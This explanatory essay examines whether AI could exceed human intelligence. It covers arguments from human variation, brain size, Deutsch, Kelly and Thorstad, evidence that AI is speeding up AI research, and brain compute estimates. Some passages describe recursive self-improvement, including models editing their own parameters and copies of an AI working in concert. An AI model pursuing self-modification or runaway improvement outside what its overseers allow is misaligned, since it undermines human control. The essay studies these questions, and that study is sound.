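There are several reasons not to take the figure of 33 literally. Hsu's notes are informal, and his estimate of 10,000 variants comes from a few thousand people, in whom the signal was weaker than the noise. The model also assumes that thousands of small effects keep adding up far beyond the observed range. Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues (2017), in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, point out that a variant affecting one trait often affects many others, so some "favourable" variants may do harm elsewhere. Hens that lay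 every day often have brittle bones, because eggshells use up so much calcium. It is also unclear what 33 standard deviations would mean, since intelligence tests rank people against other people. But the argument holds with a much smaller figure. Only about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average, so a quarter of Hsu's range, about eight standard deviations, would exceed almost everyone who has ever lived.

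### Brain size and test scores

Brain size also varies between people. A reader commenting on a sceptical post by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib (2013) argued that a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the observed human range, and should therefore be far more intelligent. This argument assumes that brain size has a large effect on intelligence.

The measured link between brain volume and IQ is weak. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Other defensible ways of analysing the same data gave values from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective reporting had probably inflated the result somewhat. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. People whose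 brains are one standard deviation larger than the mean would score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average, so brain volume is of little use for predicting any individual's score.

A correlation doesn't show that larger brains cause higher intelligence, but a genetic study of infants' head size, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, suggests that part of the link is causal. Organisation clearly matters too. Men have larger brains than women on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people. The evidence suggests that extra brain tissue helps a little when the organisation stays the same, but we can't infer from it what a tenfold increase would do.

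### How wide is the human range?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line, with a mouse far to the left and a "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching, further to the right. Because all human brains have nearly the same design, he thinks the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds. Some people infer that AI will go from the bottom of the human range to the top almost immediately.

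Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, rejects that inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's repair, because it already has the design of a fast one. Someone building a first car from scratch doesn't have that design. Likewise, the smartest people may have fewer faults in a design that all humans share, and a developer whose AI matches the least able person may not have that design. She adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago without any sudden leap.

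Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Grace concludes that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how hard it would be to build a better one.

Her project also looked at how long machines took to cross the human range. AI Impacts gives about 50 years for chess, over 30 for Go and about 20 for the computer game StarCraft. For image classification, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took only 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that even progress in Go looks sudden over a short enough period, since programs went from never having beaten a professional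 in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 within about six months.

This evidence suggests that the human range is wide in many skills, though most of the examples are games, and practice explains some of the gap between a beginner and a champion. But AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares the human range only with levels of intelligence below it and expressly leaves aside how far intelligence extends above people. Grace herself thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely, but she doesn't see how the similarity of human brains supports that.

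Her analogy of faulty rocket cars fits Hsu's model quite well, since he also attributes most differences to rare harmful variants. If both are right, the argument from variation shows how intelligent a human brain with no faults would be, which is probably well above anyone alive. The evidence that intelligence could go beyond that human level comes from the brain's limits on energy, size and growth, which a machine would not share.

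### Deutsch on universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, denies that a higher kind of mind is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares them to universal computers. Once a computer can run every program, a better one can be faster or have more memory, but it can't perform a new kind of computation. An AI that could create explanations would likewise be a person, perhaps a very fast one. Deutsch also sees no reason to single AI out, since, as *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him, "we already have billions of humans".

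An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast pressed Deutsch on whether everyone can explain what the smartest people can. In a national literacy survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, which includes people who cannot total a bank deposit slip. The interviewer asked whether people at this level could have created the theory of quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch could answer that they lack teaching or interest. But lack of teaching or interest would have to explain every such difference between people that isn't due to injury or disease, and Hsu cites studies in which identical twins raised apart have similar test scores.

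Like Turing's clerk, a person can follow every step of an explanation without understanding it. A participant in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines building a vast artificial brain that simulates a human being in the finest physical detail, and still not understanding it, because "at some point more is qualitatively different".

Deutsch can reply that people don't have to hold everything in their heads at once. Mathematicians package a long proof as a theorem and then use it as a single step. Given enough time and paper, people might understand anything a machine did. But universality doesn't determine how long they would take, and superintelligence is defined by performance. Deutsch's view counts against Vinge's "strong superhumanity", a mind that exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's, but it is compatible with a machine that does a century of good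 physics in an afternoon.

### Kelly on scales and maximums

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, but that doesn't rank it above people in intelligence. He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

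AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares the objection that intelligence has no single scale to dismissing the idea of larger-than-human machines because "largeness" is ill-defined. A lorry is larger than a person by height, weight or volume. Likewise, a superintelligence would be ahead of humans however one weighted the different domains of intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept that intelligence can be more or less general, but argue that any single score would depend on an arbitrary choice of which goals and surroundings to count. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with odd failures, and think people will probably keep some advantages as long as their brains work differently from machines. This is a forecast about what developers will build,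 and it gives no reason why the remaining weaknesses could not be removed one by one in later systems.

Kelly's trade-offs would be a reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible if they were unavoidable. They are strongest when resources are fixed, as in a human skull. A larger computer can hold one system for chemistry and another for negotiation without shrinking either, although something still has to choose between them and combine their results. Even in humans, abilities don't trade off in any simple way. Hsu notes that people who are good at mathematics are more likely than average to be good with words.

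Kelly's other objection is that intelligence must have a limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity has one. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks. He is probably right that there is a limit, since any machine has finite matter and energy, but it could be far above human intelligence. The speed limit in physics, for example, is the speed of light, which is about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter. Humans could be at the maximum only if a brain that developed under tight limits on food, birth and growth were as good as one built without them.

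### Limits set by the problems

Some problems limit what any intelligence can achieve. An ordinary adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In 2007, researchers showed that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so not even a superintelligence could beat a perfect player. Such limits rule out superhuman performance only where people have already reached them.

Chaos limits prediction because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, such as the weather. If an error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. A superintelligence might therefore predict next month's weather little better than meteorologists can. But it could still prepare better for storms, or design buildings that survive them.

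Computational hardness has a similar effect. If a problem takes 2 to the power *n* steps, a computer a million times faster can only solve problems with *n* about 20 larger in the same time. But few people need the perfect answer. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van is hard in this sense, yet programs find routes that are close to the shortest and usually better than those a person finds with a map. Hardness means that each further improvement takes much more computation, but it doesn't make human performance the practical limit.

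Science also needs experiments. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He points out that nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. If a project takes three months of thinking and nine months of experiments, infinitely fast thinking would save only three months.

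Better thinking can also change which experiments are necessary. A more capable scientist might choose a more revealing experiment, run several at once, or notice something in existing results. Other physicists had the same measurements as Einstein in 1905 but did not produce special relativity. Kelly accepts that AI could speed up science but disputes how much. The gain would be largest in mathematics, which needs few experiments, and smallest in fields like ageing research, where a trial can last as long as its subjects live.

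## What would carry a machine from human level to beyond it?

Even if a machine only matched a capable person, its owners could add hardware to it, and they could copy and alter its mind because it would be a computer file. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed such advantages for both AI and copied human brains. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon drew up a similar list that year, and Bostrom added to it in his 2014 book. The main advantages on these lists are speed, size, copying, editing, shared memory and coordination among copies. AI systems in 2026 already have several of them.

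### Is a machine ten million times faster?

A neuron can fire up to about 200 times a second, while the clock of an ordinary processor ticks about 2 billion times a second, or ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while signals between chips can approach the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times as fast. If a whole mind ran ten million times as fast as ours, it would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

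But these ratios compare individual parts, and a brain's parts all work at once. A processor that does one operation per tick would need 50 seconds to update 100 billion neurons once each. A brain can update all of them 200 times in a single second, so the processor would be 10,000 times slower. If it also needed an operation for each of a neuron's 5,000 synapses, it would be 50 million times slower. Real AI chips do thousands of operations per tick, so it is fairer to compare them with brains by total operations than by clock speed alone.

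Adding more processors helps only with work that they can share. According to Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, if a fraction *f* of a task can be divided among *n* processors, the whole task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 95 per cent of a task can be divided among processors, a thousand of them make it 19.6 times faster, and no number can make it more than 20 times faster. A language model faces a similar limit because it normally writes a passage in order, with each word depending on the ones before. Extra processors may still let a machine consider more possibilities in the same time, which Sotala compares to a larger working memory.

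Timing people and machines on the same job is more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two to three days, which would make Claude 8 to 12 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. This is one case chosen by the company, and nobody timed a person doing the same repair.

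In another of Anthropic's comparisons, two researchers and a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that carry out long tasks using software tools) studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as many hours, so although they did better, it isn't clear that they worked faster hour for hour. Their result also failed to transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

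Current models are therefore roughly ten times as fast as people at some long tasks. The ratio of clock speeds is a million times larger than that, but a tenfold advantage is still large. Sotala calculates that a mind just 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month of work every year.

### Size, copies and edits

The energy available from food and the need to fit through the birth canal limit the size of a human brain, but engineers can build a larger computer whenever they can pay for the chips and electricity. AI developers already spread a single large model across many chips. Larger models trained on more data have generally performed better, although each further gain costs more than the last.

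AI systems can also be copied in full. Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades of growth and education before doing productive work, whereas a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A company can start that many copies of a trained model far faster than it could train as many engineers. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them bring less variety than a thousand people.

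A digital mind can also be edited, though mostly by trial and error. Sotala imagines one making thousands of copies of itself, altering each differently, testing them and keeping the best. Developers do something similar when they train variants of a model and compare them, and in some experiments the AI makes the changes itself. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of such work, describes a method called Self-Rewriting, in which a model edits its own parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with 27 billion parameters improved over eight successive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

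Other systems edit only the tools, instructions and stored notes around a model. One of them, ELITE, raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. Sotala expected the value of editing to depend on whether intelligence has a compact theory or is a collection of special tricks, which could be slow to improve. Developers still only partly understand their models, so they usually can't predict which edit will help.

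AI systems share memory only in a limited sense. Sotala describes minds that pass on skills as ready-made modules, so that once one mind has learned a skill, all have it. Training does this for all copies of a model, because they start with the same parameters. But what an agent discovers during a job is usually lost unless somebody saves it. Huxiu notes that extra computing can improve an answer without changing the model that handles the next question. Agents can leave notes for each other, much as colleagues exchange memos, but this falls short of sharing a memory.

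Human groups also struggle to coordinate, because each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit. Sotala argues that copies with identical goals and no self-interest could avoid this problem. The Claude agents that worked on the supervision problem shared their findings and built on them. This is some evidence that copies can coordinate, but it is far from proof of the perfect cooperation Sotala had in mind, and people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

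### Good's intelligence explosion

The advantages above would make a human-level machine more productive. Good argued that progress would also compound. If an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, those machines can design still better ones, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement. Unlike in ordinary automation, the improved system makes the next improvements.

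Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far beyond people, so it doesn't explain how machines would pass the human level. It also leaves open how much better each new machine would be. If each improvement were smaller than the one before, intelligence could keep rising forever but never get far above its starting level.

### Chalmers on extendible methods

Chalmers's version starts at the human level. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent systems. His argument, with AI+ again meaning AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, runs roughly as follows:

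1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If people produce AI by an extendible method, they will be able to extend the method soon after.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.

"Soon after" means within decades here. The argument doesn't require a machine to improve itself, since human engineers could do all the extending.

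Chalmers points out that the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, having a child, is not extendible. Parents can have more children or have them sooner, but neither produces anyone beyond the human range. Training a Go program by having it play against itself is extendible. Its programmers can give it a larger network and let it play more games, and the same procedure that takes it from random moves to amateur strength takes it past every professional. The procedure does not rely on human play, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

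Language models are a harder case because developers first train them to predict text that people have written. A perfect predictor of one person's writing would write like that person, so more training of this kind might bring a model closer to human performance without taking it much further. But a model can combine what millions of writers know, and developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In one standard test at Anthropic, Claude is given a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The score is based on measured speed, so it isn't limited to what people can achieve. Chalmers's third premise is therefore most convincing for tasks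 where a machine can check its own success, and least convincing where human judgment is the only standard.

To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers adds a proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than its designer, the 25th is more than ten times as capable as the machine that started the process. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

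### Thorstad and Hanson on runaway growth

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks diminishing gains are much more likely. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good evidence for the long period of accelerating growth that would have to follow.

Chalmers supported proportionality by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that a modest difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

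Later discoveries usually take more effort. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

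Chips still kept improving throughout those years because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable, and he is probably right about human researchers, because their number is limited. AI researchers could be copied, which would make their supply easier to increase. If better AI provides research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, progress speeds up; otherwise it slows down. Thorstad's examples show that problems get harder, but not which effect would be larger when each improvement also adds to the number and ability of the researchers.

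Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps took no time and the rest ran at their old speed, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Improving hardware means digging mines and building factories and power stations, and AI can't make all of that thousands of times faster overnight. Transistors are also nearing the size of atoms. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could go from human level to superintelligence within days. But they limit how quickly machines improve more than how far, since a factory that takes three years to build still produces chips.

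Thorstad's remaining objection is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks.

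Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chess and Go programs followed the pattern Thorstad describes and still passed the best human players, so linear gains don't prevent superhuman performance, though they do count against an explosion.

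The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, objects that Good treats invention as the work of a single mind, when most progress comes from many small improvements that firms and researchers around the world make and copy from one another. A machine as able as one good engineer would add one engineer to an industry that employs many thousands, so Hanson doubts that a single project could suddenly get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to rewrite its own design could gain much more than a company that buys better tools, because human inventors have never been able to redesign their own brains.

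Copying weakens Hanson's objection, since a company that can build one such engineer can soon run thousands. But rivals can do the same, and he may well be right that progress would spread through the whole industry. His objection is about who gets ahead and how suddenly, and he does not deny that digital minds would be powerful. Sotala cites Hanson's estimate that workers who can be copied could quickly dominate large parts of the economy.

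### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently this debate relied on analogies, but AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

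Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes, so a company could hand every task to AI and make no more progress than before.

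In August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data for 11 weeks. That autumn METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

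Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

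In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be roughly right. If half of the work went 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

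People also still supply most of the ideas. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the researchers responsible for its initial training credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, though some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

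Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. This suggests that the models are improving. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly, it does not show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.

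All this is good evidence that part of Good's feedback loop exists: AI is helping to build better AI, and probably speeds up the work at one leading company. It is much weaker evidence of an explosion. A rise from one steady pace to about twice that pace could be a one-time gain, and Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies here too, because one stretch of a curve doesn't show where the curve goes next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September 2026 review of published experiments, found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but had not yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following year, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* that progress could slow down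 as well as speed up.

### Passing the human level without a runaway

Superhuman AI does not depend on whether machines can improve themselves. Chess programs overtook the world champion in the 1990s without redesigning themselves. Over several decades, human programmers improved the software and engineers built faster chips. Developers could pass the human level in other fields in the same way, with or without AI as an assistant.

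Even a feedback loop that dies out can leave a machine more intelligent than it was at the start. In the example where each gain is half the one before, a machine that begins level with the most intelligent human finishes about 21 per cent ahead. That is far from superintelligence, but it is already AI+. Its owners could run it faster and make thousands of copies. A thousand copies working ten times as fast as a person would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, less whatever they lost to coordination and waiting for experiments.

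Thorstad's argument doesn't imply that machines would stop at the human level. New drugs became harder to find and transistors approached the size of atoms for reasons that have nothing to do with how intelligent people are. Obstacles like these might stop AI well below human ability or far above it, or slow its progress so much that it takes a century to get from one to the other.

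## How much computing does a human brain do?

The fourth step of the argument is that computing hardware is powerful enough for human-level intelligence, or can become so. Checking this requires comparing the computing power of brains and computers. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so researchers estimate how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to match the brain. Their estimates run from about 10^12 to more than 10^21 operations a second, a billionfold range.

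### Moravec's retina calculation

By the 1990s engineers had written robot-vision programs that did some of the work of the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used these programs to find an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve carries about a million fibres from the retina to the brain. Each reports on edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, so the retina makes about a million detections per image.
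2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 million instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10^14 instructions a second.

An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision.

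Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he admits is probably too few to simulate a neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

One of Moravec's two checks on the result compares the brain's memory with its speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain has 10^14 bytes of memory, or one byte for each instruction per second. Computers have kept to roughly the same ratio throughout their history. But Moravec attributes their ratio to customers, who want machines that can run through their memory in about a second, so the match with the brain may be a coincidence.

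The other check, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), uses Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The match would have counted against Moravec's estimate for the whole brain only if Deep Blue had needed more computing than that.

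### Enough, required and equivalent

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He concluded that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a computer with the right software to do the brain's tasks equally well, though such software might be very difficult to produce. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at below 10 per cent.

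These probabilities express his personal confidence. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He uses "tasks" to mean any cognitive task that a brain can perform, such as writing a program to solve a difficult problem within an hour, or reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

Carlsmith explains the word "enough" in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and can study only one existing bridge, which is steel. The builder might work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough.

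That doesn't mean 100,000 bricks are required, since a cleverer design might need half as many. Similarly, a program that works nothing like a brain might perform the same tasks with far less computing. A single working design proves that an amount is enough, but proving that the amount is required would mean ruling out every design that needs less. The brain is therefore much better evidence of how much computing is enough than of how much is required.

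People often call a computer "equivalent" to a brain without saying in what respect, but the comparison depends on what is measured. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below one instruction a second, and by that measure a pocket calculator outperforms a brain. Carlsmith avoids the word "equivalent" and asks only whether a given amount of computing power would be enough to do what a brain does.

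### Scaling up from part of the brain

Moravec's approach uses what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which measures the computing used by a machine that can already do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's version undercounts what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adapts to changes in the light.

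The scaling is also uncertain. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, and perhaps a million times as many synapses. Depending on the ratio used, Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and probably changes less with experience.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes the retina sends out. In 2017 Eleanor Batty and colleagues published a network that captured about 80 per cent of the predictable variation in the firing of primate retinal cells. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network for every fibre of the optic nerve would take 10^14 FLOP/s, 100,000 times Moravec's figure. For a 2019 network trained on salamander cells, the estimate is about 10^13 FLOP/s. Scaling these two figures up to a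 whole brain gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats these high figures as weak evidence, because researchers chose the size of their networks without showing that smaller ones would fail. The salamander network would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a 50-by-50-pixel black-and-white image. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can name the main object in ten larger colour pictures every second with half as much computation. A program that recognises dogs presumably has to find their edges first, so some of the retina's work must take much less computation than the salamander network suggests.

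Another estimate starts from the classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. The visual cortex does something similar with signals from the eyes, and it contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex did nothing except classify images, and the classifier did that equally well, 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s would be enough for the whole brain.

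But the visual cortex does much more than classify images. When researchers recorded from 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys' brains, the image shown explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for only about half of them. In mice, the animal's movements also affect activity in this area. If classifying images were 1 per cent of the visual cortex's work, the estimate for the whole brain would rise to between 10^13 and 10^14. Nobody knows the true percentage, so the classifier shows little more than that some visual tasks take surprisingly little computing.

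### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts events in the brain without asking what each region is for. It relies on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A computer model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. For ordinary signalling between neurons, the calculation is a multiplication:

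- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second.
- Each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model.
- The total is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Earlier estimates assumed much higher firing rates. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 100 spikes a second and reached about 10^17 operations a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that to be the average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings can also make average firing rates look too high, because researchers looking for active neurons easily miss those that rarely fire.

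One FLOP is enough each time a spike arrives if the spike simply raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because a computer can model that as one addition. The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Estimates of how much information a synapse stores range from less than one bit to about five bits, while a standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers.

The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for modelling that. Synapses are also unreliable and often release no chemical when a spike arrives. Carlsmith doubts that imitating this would take much computation, since adding random noise to a program is easy.

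The multiplication counts computation only when a spike reaches a synapse. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps a second and one FLOP per update, the total rises to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Shorter steps would raise it further, and some neurons do need fine timing. Those in an owl's hearing system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Such precision may be rare in the rest of the brain, and Carlsmith thinks simulations update idle synapses for engineering reasons, not because thought requires it.

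### How complicated is a single neuron?

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. If a computer has to work out a thousand times a second whether each neuron fires, this can take as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one.

In the artificial networks that run today's AI, each unit adds up its inputs and applies one simple operation to the sum. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron uses equations for the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and takes about 10,000 times as much computing. A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich falls between the two. He argues that it reproduces the same varieties of firing as Hodgkin–Huxley with about a hundredth of the computing. Even applying the Hodgkin–Huxley model to every neuron in the brain would take only about 10^17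 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks that model includes more detail than necessary.

In their usual forms, all three models treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, branches that can generate their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Two signals that arrive close together on one branch may have a different effect than they would on separate branches, so some neuroscientists regard each branch as a small processor.

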